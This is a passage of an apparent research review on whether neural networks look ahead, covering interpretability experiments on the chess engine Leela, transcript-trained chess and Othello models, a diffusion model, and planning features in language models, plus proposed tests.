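One of their examples is almost the running puzzle with the colours reversed. Black sacrifices a knight on g3, White's h-pawn captures it, and a black rook gives mate on h6. The earliest layers favour queen moves and captures. The sacrifice first ranks highest about halfway through the network, with 26.7%, but then a queen check that loses the queen overtakes it. Three layers from the end, the rook's move to h6 ranks highest, with 51.7%. The sacrifice recovers to 49.2% in the next-to-last layer and reaches 87.5% in the output.

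Sandmann and colleagues describe the rook's move as a positional idea that may pin White's h-pawn, but it is also the mating move, played two plies too early. Leela seems to store information about future moves on the same squares that the policy head reads, so the lens could be showing a planned move as if it were Leela's choice for the current turn. This is only a guess from one example, but it is a reason not to assume that every intermediate policy is about the current move.

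### Solutions that the output loses

In many puzzles, the network ranks the correct move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Their look-ahead experiments used the 8,648 forgotten puzzles that met nearly the same conditions as the original set.

The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles with lost solutions, and its first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%. Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. The line ends in checkmate in 45.6%, and about half of those are mates in two, which take only three plies.

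Some of the intermediate "solutions" could be accidents. The early layers tend to rank captures highly, most of the solutions are captures, and a puzzle qualifies if any one layer ranks the right move first. Requiring Leela to find the later moves doesn't rule out accidents, because the researchers tested those moves with the later positions already on the board.

Given the look-ahead experiments, accidents are a poor explanation for the whole set. A probe finds the third ply with up to 79% accuracy in the lost puzzles, compared with 90% in the solved ones. Part of that gap comes from the puzzles themselves, because probes on an untrained network also do worse on the lost ones. Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present if patching the third ply's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares. Of the lost puzzles they could test, 85.9% met this threshold,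 whereas an unimportant square would meet it about 5% of the time.

To test whether the intermediate solutions need this information, they cut the single attention weight in L12H12 that carries it from the third ply's target to the first's. They used 2,068 puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and had the correct move on top in the next-to-last layer. The correct move dropped from the top in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights. Cutting the matching weight in L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. The information can also travel by other routes, so the 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower limits.

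Leela therefore often represents the winning line in puzzles that it goes on to get wrong. The critic's argument about h4 still applies, because a memorised pattern could also be active in the middle of the network, depend on the rook's future square, and then be outweighed by a stronger signal for another move.

### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the losses to learned preferences for safe play. In ordinary games, quiet moves are usually right and sacrifices are usually wrong, so a network that has learned this will be biased against the rare sacrifice that works. Most of the losses seem to occur in the final feed-forward network, since 63.4% of the lost puzzles are still solved just before it, after the attention part of the last layer.

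To measure such preferences, the researchers used terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation function. For a term c, such as king safety, they calculated how much the policy at layer l would change it on average:

Δc_l = Σ π_l(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position before m)]

where π_l(m) is the probability of move m at that layer. Across 10,000 positions from games between engines, early and middle layers tended towards moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers moved towards protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

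They then tried to reverse this shift by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations:

h′ = h + α · n · d

Here d is the direction that most increases the network's preference for a term, n is the typical length of the vectors at that layer, and α is the strength. They calculated d from the engine games, not from puzzles, and added the same vector at all 64 squares.

The best setting made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats, with a strength of α = −0.5 in the next-to-last layer. On 10,000 general puzzles, Leela solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. On puzzles the researchers hadn't used to choose the strength, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the same setting, Leela also solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers hadn't used to choose the setting either. Random vectors did much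 worse.

The steering clearly changes what Leela plays, but it is less clear that it recovers a solution Leela had already computed. In 98.3% of the lost puzzles, the correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so almost anything that makes Leela more aggressive should help. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no recorded intermediate solution to recover.

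Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the effect was only a preference for certain kinds of move. Terms that distinguish such moves better also steered better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering lost puzzles. But all four safety-related terms worked better than this relationship predicts, though the safety of Leela's own king did so only slightly, so the type of move doesn't explain everything.

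Steering much earlier, at the third layer, also provides evidence for an override. In the lost puzzles that this recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to normal through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds arose in the last layer. This would be expected if steering weakened a late bias rather than helped Leela find the tactic. The researchers acknowledge that they can't describe how the network implements the bias, that Stockfish's terms may not match Leela's concepts, and that they tested the cause in only one network.

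### What training would have asked for

Leela was trained to match a search, not to solve puzzles, so its quiet moves could in principle have matched its training targets. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search that generates those targets on each lost puzzle, with the original settings. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Leela's final policy typically gives the correct move only about 16%, so its quiet moves are errors even by the standard of its own training.

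The last layer still helps overall, raising Leela's rating by about 600 points. The next-to-last layer's policy is closer to the training target 77.5% of the time on the lost puzzles, but only 7.3% of the time on the solved ones. Some of this contrast arises because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the last layer got them right.

Many of these positions also need little calculation. As an ordinary engine with external search, Leela plays the correct move in 53.7% of the lost puzzles when its search is limited to eight nodes, and in 97.8% with 800. MCTS scores a checkmate as a certain win, so once it has found a forced mate, the risk of a sacrifice no longer matters. The network's internal computation doesn't have this property, so the network can represent the moves of a mate in two and still choose a safer move.

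### The value head in both studies

Both studies also used the value head, with results that seem to conflict. The figures for composed problems are for the mates.

| Average winning chance before the first move | Composed problems | Lichess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Leela finds the first move | About 40% | 63.0% |
| Leela misses the first move | About 30% | 21.6% |

The 41-point gap on the Lichess puzzles looks like the jump in confidence that the critic didn't find. This fits Jenner's suggestion that Leela understands more of the puzzles it solves when a weak network can't guess the answers. But the selection of puzzles also widens the gap, because the solved Lichess puzzles are ones where Leela strongly favours the correct move, while the critic counted every problem where that move ranked first. A network that strongly favours a winning move tends to predict a win, however it chose the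 move.

Sandmann and colleagues also report that in 97.0% of the lost puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after Leela's chosen move. On average, it gives the position after the correct move a 75.6% chance of winning. This is consistent with the critic's result, because the value head receives a different position in each case. Once the sacrifice is on the board, there is one ply less to foresee. For the puzzle position itself, Leela assigns a higher probability to a loss (36.3%) than to a win.

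This is awkward for the idea that Leela has worked out the win and then simply prefers to play safe. If it had, one might expect the value head to report the win even when the policy head plays something else. Sandmann and colleagues explain the low forecast with a relation that should hold between the two heads:

V(s) = Σ π(m) · V(position after m)

If the policy gives the winning move a low probability, the forecast should also be low. The right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the value head's 21.6%.

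The two heads are therefore consistent with each other, but both are wrong. A search chooses the moves in Leela's training games, and in these positions it would almost always favour the winning one, so an accurate forecast would be much higher. Both heads use the output of the same last layer, so a bias there could distort both forecasts. Or Leela may never have fully computed the win. Applying the value head to the next-to-last layer might help distinguish these explanations, because the forecast should be higher there if Leela computed the win and the last layer obscured it.

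### Which algorithms remain plausible

The lost mates in two are the best evidence against a reliable internal calculation. The composed problems are weaker evidence against it, because luck and unfamiliar positions could explain much of that result. If "algorithm" means a procedure that establishes a forced win with near certainty, which is what the critic meant by "look-ahead", Leela's network probably doesn't have one that works consistently.

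The opposite extreme, a large collection of unrelated patterns, also fits the evidence poorly. A few attention heads carry information about future moves in thousands of different puzzles, and one of them does so even when Leela gets the answer wrong. It is not obvious why unrelated patterns would use the same few heads. Patterns built from shared parts could still produce these results, much as Othello-GPT seems to work out the board state from many local rules.

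In a weaker sense, an "algorithm" is a shared mechanism that connects present moves with future ones and whose result is one of several influences on the chosen move. Sandmann and colleagues' results suggest that such a mechanism would not be the only cause of Leela's choice, even when Leela represents the right line. The results don't show whether the mechanism can handle a combination that Leela has never seen.

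### Removing a pattern from training

The two accounts lead to different predictions about whether a network will generalise to new combinations. The critic suggested training a network to choose moves and to predict forced mates, while leaving one tactical pattern out of the mate-prediction data. A network that looks ahead could play through the moves it already knows and recognise the mate at the end, whereas one that relies on memorised patterns would have no example connecting the position with mate.

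Jenner expected the network to succeed if the missing pattern was narrow, but was unsure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. The network might also succeed without look-ahead. If both predictions use the same layers, what it learns from choosing the moves could carry over to predicting the mate.

A cleaner test would be to train a copy of Leela without any position in which a knight sacrifice draws a pawn away and a rook then mates on the open file, while keeping positions that contain either step alone. The removal would also have to cover positions inside the searches that produce the training targets, or the network could learn the pattern from those. One would then compare how often this copy and an ordinary one find the sacrifice, with other tactics as a control.

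Repeating the experiment with increasingly broad removals would address Jenner's point that there is no sharp boundary. The first removal might cover only sacrifices on g6, and the last might cover every sacrifice that opens a line for mate. If performance collapsed after the narrowest removal, the network would be relying on specific patterns, whereas if it held up after the broadest, the network would be combining moves it had not learned as a unit.

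The black bishop on d2 allows a stricter version of the test. The training data would include the sacrifice and ordinary bishop moves, but never a bishop blocking this kind of mate. Researchers could then show the network the same position with and without the bishop. If the network rejected the sacrifice only when the bishop was there, and did so because the bishop could block the mate, it would have to be connecting a move it knows with a future position in which it has never seen that move matter. An edit that hides the link between d2 and h6 should then make the network favour the sacrifice again.

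## Combining the two findings in one network

Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess models show that a transformer can learn to work out a position from a list of moves. Leela shows that a transformer given the position can learn to represent its own later moves. Each network was tested for only one of these abilities, so the findings do not establish that a language model trained on chess games has both.

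### What follows from two existence results

Let T(n) mean that network n tracks the state from a transcript, and P(n) that it looks ahead. The evidence supports

∃n T(n) and ∃n P(n)

where ∃n means "there is a network n such that". The claim about a single network is

∃n [T(n) and P(n)]

and it doesn't follow from the other two.

A network that reads a game transcript and chooses a move with look-ahead is almost certainly possible. Walker and Lyons trained a transformer that outputs the exact position after 99.96% of the plies in human games, and passing that position to Leela would combine the two abilities. It is an open question whether training one network to predict moves produces anything similar.

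If m is the transcript, the best continuation is y = G(F(m)), where F plays the moves through and G analyses the resulting position. Training rewards any function that produces the right y, whether or not it computes the position along the way. After e2e4 d7d5 e4d5 d8d5, a network can predict b1c3 without working out the board or Black's reply, because these five moves often appear together in its training data.

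To combine the two findings in one network, researchers would have to recover both the board and future moves with probes, then show that the network computes those moves from the board it represents and that they affect the move it chooses. Successful probes alone would not be enough, because the network might use its board representation only to avoid illegal moves and separately predict a familiar continuation from the last few moves.

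### Room for both in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a transcript model has to use some of them to work out the board. If it settles the board by layer s, and look-ahead from a finished board takes k more layers, a network with L layers can do both in one pass only if

s + k ≤ L

Fitting both board tracking and look-ahead into one network of similar depth could be difficult. The board probe on Karvonen's 8-layer model peaks at layer 6, and the 16-layer model reaches similar accuracy only at layer 12, which leaves two and four layers for look-ahead. Leela receives the board as input, and its future-move probe peaks after layer 12 of 15. Adding 12 layers of tracking to 12 of look-ahead gives 24, more than any of these models has.

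This sum is only an inference from two different networks. It may be too pessimistic, because information becomes useful before the layer where a probe reads it most accurately. Karvonen's smaller model also needs only six layers to compute a nearly perfect board. A 16-layer model whose training rewarded planning more might finish the board by its sixth layer too and have ten layers left. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the board is already final in the middle layers of their eight-layer Othello model. A network could also start analysing the squares around the enemy king before it had worked out the rest of the board.

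The sum may also be too optimistic. Leela has a vector for every square, so each layer can process many parts of the board at once. Karvonen's models have only the vector at the latest character and what they can retrieve from earlier ones, so they might need more than 12 layers for look-ahead that Leela does in 12.

Drawing on earlier characters doesn't remove the limit, because a vector at layer 10 can use only the vectors that layer 9 produced for those characters. No chain of computation from the transcript to the next prediction is therefore longer than L layers. The model could still reuse some analysis of the previous position, since it often applies to the current one.

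Writing the move out adds depth. When the model writes "N" for a knight move, that character is fed back into the network and passes through another L layers before the model writes the square. But the character carries at most five bits, because the vocabulary has only 32 characters. The model would have to select the knight as the piece to move in the first pass, but could leave the choice between knight moves to the next.

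### Input against training target

Depth matters only if training rewards looking ahead. As the earlier comparison of Othello-GPT and Leela showed, training on random legal moves does not reward it, training on human moves rewards it somewhat, and training on the output of a search rewards it most. Sorting the known networks by input and training target shows which combinations researchers have tested.

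In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a board-input network on estimates from the chess engine Stockfish 16. The engine estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. Their largest transformer has 16 layers and 270 million parameters, and it reads the position as text. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, getting every move right in each.

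Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorisation can't explain this, because almost every game contains positions that never occurred in training. This rules out recall of whole boards, but a network that had learned patterns spanning several moves could also use them on new boards. The result therefore doesn't settle the dispute about Leela.

The main network is also awkward to test for look-ahead, because the comparison of first moves happens outside it. The network receives a position and one candidate move, and estimates how good that move is. A program runs it once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. A probe for the opponent's reply would still be informative. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that outputs the best move directly, which would be closer to Leela's policy head.

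Maia-2 is a board-input network that predicts the move a person at a given level would play, including mistakes. Its inputs are the position and the rating categories of both players. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on it for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed between beginner and expert rating settings, although the moves were much worse at low ratings.

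They then collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at a low rating but finds the best move at a high one. Retraining only the output layer raised Maia-2's best-move accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The information needed for the better move was therefore available in the layers below.

The 172 concepts all describe the current position, so these probes don't test for look-ahead. But the result matters for any look-ahead test on a network that imitates people. A transcript model that fails to play a winning sacrifice may have represented the combination and predicted that a typical player would miss it.

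Karvonen trained his larger transcript model on human games. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of it on the games of ten grandmasters, with about 1,200 to 11,000 games for each player. Every copy played better than the original.

There are also transcript models trained to predict an engine's moves, including those that Balogh and Jelasity trained on Stockfish's games against other engines. The engines chose these moves by search, but the network receives only the transcript.

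The table also includes a model from *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026). The model receives a picture of the board and learns from puzzle solutions checked by a chess engine.

| Input | Training target | Networks | State tracking | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Random legal moves | None known | Not needed | No test known |
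| Board | Human games | Maia-2, Maia-3 | Not needed | No test known |
| Board | Engine or search output | Leela, AlphaZero, Ruoss and colleagues' transformers, the diffusion model | Not needed | Tested in Leela and the diffusion model |
| Transcript | Random legal moves | Othello-GPT, three of Balogh and Jelasity's training sets | Tested | No test known |
| Transcript | Human games | Karvonen's models and their grandmaster versions, the tournament Othello-GPT | Tested in Karvonen's models and Othello-GPT | No test known |
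| Transcript | Engine or search output | Balogh and Jelasity's models of engine games | Tested | No test known |

There seems to be no published experiment that probes or patches a transcript-trained chess or Othello model for future moves. In the table, all the tests of look-ahead are on networks that see the board, and all the tests of tracking are on models that read the moves. The difference between Leela and Karvonen's models could therefore come from the input, the training target or what researchers looked for.

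The networks in the last row are the best place to look for both abilities together, because they have to work out the board and their target contains the results of a search. Balogh and Jelasity's engine models are still an imperfect choice, because they learn which move Stockfish played, while Leela learns how much of the search went to each move. Half of the plies they have to predict also come from engines of varying strength.

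Playing strength can't replace the missing tests. Ruoss and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model, the full list of moves, and it solved 66.5% of their puzzles. AlphaZero's policy network, which was trained on search output, solved 56.1% without search. A language model can evidently solve tactical puzzles from a transcript, but this one may have done so by recognising patterns.

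### Future moves in a network that sees a picture

Razlighi and colleagues started from image generators that companies had already trained on ordinary pictures. Their main model takes a picture of a chessboard and returns the same picture with one move marked, blue for the square the piece leaves and red for the square where it lands. It is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over several steps. After training on three million Lichess puzzles, it found the right first move in 56.0% of new puzzles, or 62.5% when the researchers read the move after a single step.

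The model is a board-input network because the picture shows where all the pieces are, though the model has to recognise them by their appearance. Its training never requires it to draw the opponent's reply or its own next move. To test whether it represents these moves anyway, Razlighi and colleagues trained probes on a version that had learned from one million puzzles.

The researchers recorded the model's activations after four of its 32 layers and averaged them into one vector of 4,096 numbers for each square. A linear probe scored every square by how likely it was to be part of the opponent's reply, and another probe did the same for the player's follow-up. They trained the probes on 20,000 puzzles that the model had never seen and tested them on 3,679 others.

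For the reply, they left out the two squares of the first move. Otherwise a probe could do well just by finding the red mark, since the opponent often captures the piece that has just moved. For the follow-up, they left out the squares of both earlier plies.

They trained the same kind of probe on several other inputs. One is a plain description of the board that lists the pieces on all the squares around each square, along with whose turn it is. Another adds the correct first move. The table gives average precision, which is 100% when the right squares always rank first.

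| Input to the probe | Opponent's reply | Player's follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Board description | 32.1% | 38.0% |
| Board description and true first move | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Image model before chess training | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| Image model after chess training | 47.8% | 47.1% |

The trained model beats the best baseline by 7.0 points for the reply and 5.7 for the follow-up, with 95% intervals of about ±1 point. Both moves are easiest to read halfway through the network, and both can already be read at the first step, before the model has drawn anything.

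These gains are small compared with the 77-point gap between Leela and its untrained copy, but they are measured against a much stricter baseline. An untrained network mixes the pieces together with random weights, which can make the board harder for a simple probe to read, so a low score may only reflect that mixing. The board description avoids this problem because it doesn't pass through random weights.

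Adding the first move makes the baseline stricter again, because many replies are easy to guess from the move they answer. A probe on a trained network could therefore find the reply from the network's choice of first move and the pieces nearby, even if the network had computed nothing about the reply. The baseline accounts for this, and its probe even has an advantage, because it always receives the correct first move, while the network gets that move wrong in more than half of the puzzles.

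A probe given only the board and the first move, without the network's activations, scores 40.9% for the reply. That is more than four fifths of the score with the trained model's activations. Jenner and colleagues didn't report this comparison for Leela, so it is unknown how much of the 92% accuracy a probe could reach without Leela's activations. The two studies also use different puzzles and measures, so their results can't be compared directly.

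The baseline is incomplete because a linear probe on the board description can't tell whether a rook's path to a square is open. A network that had learned only which pieces attack which squares would give the probe information it can't compute from the description, and part of the 7.0 points may come from that. A stronger baseline would add attacks, pins and legal moves to the description.

### A future that the network draws but doesn't use

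Razlighi and colleagues also trained a video model that comes close to combining the two abilities. It draws the first move, the board after it, the reply, the next board and so on, for up to eight plies. After a legal first move, it draws all 64 squares of the new board correctly 99.1% of the time, falling to 93.6% after the fourth ply. One network therefore updates a position and predicts later moves from it. But it receives the starting position and sees the correct board after every ply during training, so it doesn't have to discover the board as a transcript model does.

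The researchers tested whether the future the model draws affects its first move. They forced the frames with the opponent's reply to show either the best refutation of the model's move or a weak answer. Switching between the two changed the first move in only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles. The model also tends to draw replies that would make its wrong moves work. It draws the best reply 51.4% of the time after a correct first move, but only 28.6% of the time after a wrong one.

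Learning to draw the continuation still helped. With the same million puzzles, a model that learned only the first move was right 33.7% of the time, compared with 41.7% for one that also learned the rest of the line. Razlighi and colleagues conclude that training the model to predict the continuation improves its choice of move, but that the model doesn't use its drawing when it chooses.

The image model's probes therefore show only that it represents later moves, not that it uses them to choose the current one. The video model doesn't seem to use later moves this way, even though its frames show them. But the frames are outputs, so the model could still use an internal representation of the future that the researchers didn't alter.

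### Planning in language models

Language models that read ordinary text face the same kind of task as transcript models. *Agentic Large Language Models* discusses Othello-GPT's internal board alongside an experiment on planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Haiku wrote the first word of that line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that word's features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

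*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as evidence against the view that such models can look only one token ahead. However, the board representation and the rhyme planning were found in different networks, so, like the Othello-GPT and Leela findings, they don't show both abilities in one network. A rhyme is also a simpler goal, because the model can find a word that fits, such as "rabbit", without working out a hidden state from the text.

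Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a general test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They count a sparse autoencoder feature as planning only if it promotes a word that the model will write later, and if suppressing it changes the next word, changes at least one word between that and the later word, and removes the later word from the text.

They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. On the carrot rhyme, no part of the network met both conditions. Gemma still finished its line with "habit", but the features for that word affected the output only at the last moment, so it seems to have found the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They also tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma on 60 short programming tasks it could solve, and got a clear result for 24. The model planned in 13 of these and improvised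 in 11.

One of the planned solutions forms the largest possible number from a list of digits. Just before the model writes the first line of code, it has a feature that promotes "sort". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a different program, which never sorted the digits and failed the tests.

The second condition is weaker than it looks, because changing the first word often changes the rest of the text, and that alone may remove the later word. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first condition, but the researchers acknowledge that some features promote one future word alongside several unrelated ones.

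These results make look-ahead in a transcript model more plausible, since they show that next-word training doesn't prevent it. But they don't show that a transcript model does look ahead. One model can write a rhyme without planning that is as good as another model's planned rhyme, and the same model can plan on one task but not on a similar one. Nainani and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small models showed little sign of representing future words and larger ones showed somewhat more, and Karvonen's models are far smaller than Gemma.

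The closest work to a joint test is *Unlocking the Future* (2024), which studied language models that plan how to stack coloured blocks. It trained probes on the same activations to predict both the current arrangement and the model's later decisions. Both could be read from early layers. Over the next five steps, the probes were less accurate the further ahead the decision was.

This is evidence that one language model can represent a changing state and its own future choices at the same time. The task is much easier than chess because there is no opponent and each step changes little. The probes also don't show that the model uses the arrangement it represents to make its later decisions. If a probe could predict the next block from the task description alone, finding it in the activations would mean little, so the comparison with the input matters here as much as in chess.

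### The position and the moves together

Researchers could directly separate the difficulty of tracking the board from the ability to look ahead by training three copies of one network on the same target. One copy would receive the transcript, one the position and one both. No such experiment seems to have been published.

Ruoss and colleagues list some agents that receive only the position and others that receive the game history, but these also differ in size, training and use of search. They warn against drawing conclusions from such comparisons. Leela's standard version receives some history, but as earlier positions, so it doesn't have to work out the board from the moves.

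QUEEN, a system from *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), combines a position with moves in another way. It connects a small language model to Leela's activations through new attention layers. To train these layers, the researchers gave Leela a position and asked the language model questions about it, including what the board would look like after a given sequence of one to eight moves.

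These questions require state tracking from a known position but not look-ahead, because the moves are in the question. Correct answers wouldn't show that Leela itself represents the later boards, since the new layers could learn to read a board from Leela and apply the moves to it. But QUEEN suggests that a language model can take the position from one network and update it from text, which is part of what a combined network would have to do.

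Using three copies of one network would make the results easier to interpret. Suppose a probe found the player's next move at layer 8 in the copy given the position and at layer 13 in the copy given only the transcript. The five-layer difference would roughly measure how many extra layers the network needs to work out the board. If the probe failed only in the transcript copy, adding layers to that copy would show whether depth was the obstacle. If it failed in all three, the problem would lie with the training target or the size of the network.

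### Carrying the Leela tests over

Jenner and colleagues' experiments depend on being able to put a piece on a square without supplying the moves that brought it there, and on Leela having a separate vector for each square. Transcript models have neither feature, so testing them for look-ahead requires substitutes for both.

Pairs of legal games can replace the altered positions. For the knight sacrifice on g6, one game would lead to the puzzle with h6 empty. The other would have the same moves, except that Black would move a bishop to h6, where it spoils the mate, instead of to a harmless square. A program could generate such pairs by changing one move in a real game and checking that the later moves remain legal.

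The two texts must also line up character by character. In standard notation, changing a move can add a check sign or require a later knight move to include its starting column. Either addition would shift all the text after it. UCI notation avoids this problem.

As with Leela, the researchers would keep the pairs in which the model's choice of move changes and a weaker model's doesn't. They might not find many with Karvonen's models, which play at about club level. The grandmaster versions or the models trained on engine games would be better candidates.

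A second set of pairs, in which two games reach the same position by different move orders, could serve as a control, because the network should choose much the same move in both games. If swapping activations between them has a large effect, the swap is changing something about the history of the game, and the effects in the first set need to be larger than that.

Replacing the whole vector at the latest character would be too crude, since it contains the board, the estimate of the players' skill and anything else the model has worked out. Researchers could instead change only the part that a board probe reads. If x is the vector in the clean game and x_c the one in the altered game, the edit is

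x′ = x + P_q(x_c − x)

where P_q keeps only the directions that the probe uses for square q. With q = h6, the model should behave as if the bishop were there, while the rest of the vector stays the same. The edit has to come at a point where the model has finished processing the last move. Balogh and Jelasity train their probes only on the token that completes a move for this reason.

The same edit on h4 would not reproduce the main result from Leela. Leela's vector for h4 can hold any information about that square, including about a rook that might arrive there later. A board probe's directions for h4 represent only what stands there now, and the square is empty in both games. There is no reason to expect the language model to store a rook that might arrive later in the same directions as one already on the square.

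The researchers would therefore need a second probe, trained to find the player's next move. Its baseline should be at least as strict as the diffusion model's, with the true board and first move as input. It would also help to give the same probe the board that the model represents, in case the model's mistakes make some later moves easier or harder to predict.

A successful probe would still not show that the model uses the later move to choose the current one. Transcript models learn to predict every move in a game, and they can use the vectors of earlier characters when processing later ones. The model might work out a likely follow-up early because it will soon have to predict that move, much as the video model generates a future that has no effect on its first move.

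Two edits could distinguish these cases. The first would put the bishop on h6 in the represented board at an early or middle layer. If the model plans from that board, the later layers should represent the rook's move to h4 less strongly, and the knight sacrifice should become less likely. The second would keep the bishop on h6 but restore the representation of the rook's move to what it was in the clean game. If the sacrifice then becomes more likely again, the board affects the choice at least partly through the later rook move.

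The third edit would weaken only the rook's move, while a board probe confirms that the represented position hasn't changed. The sacrifice should again become less likely. Jenner and colleagues couldn't get a clear result from a similar edit in Leela, because other changes of the same size also made it play worse. The researchers would therefore need to compare the edit with equally strong edits in unrelated directions. The result would be more convincing if the edit led the model to a different move that suits a different follow-up. Karvonen's edits also blurred nearby pieces, so the researchers would have to check that the rest of the represented board stays the same.

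The researchers could cut the single connection from h4 to g6 in Leela's L12H12 because each square is a separate token. This test has no direct counterpart in a transcript model, where the board, the rook's move and the knight's move may all be in the vector at the latest character. Feed-forward layers could then combine them without any attention between squares.

A negative result would be hard to interpret. The model might have too few layers to look ahead, its training might not reward planning enough, or it might store later moves in a form that a linear probe can't read. Running the same tests on the copy that receives the position would help, because that copy has the same design and training target but doesn't have to track the board. If the tests found look-ahead in that copy but not in the transcript copy, the difference in input would be the likely cause.
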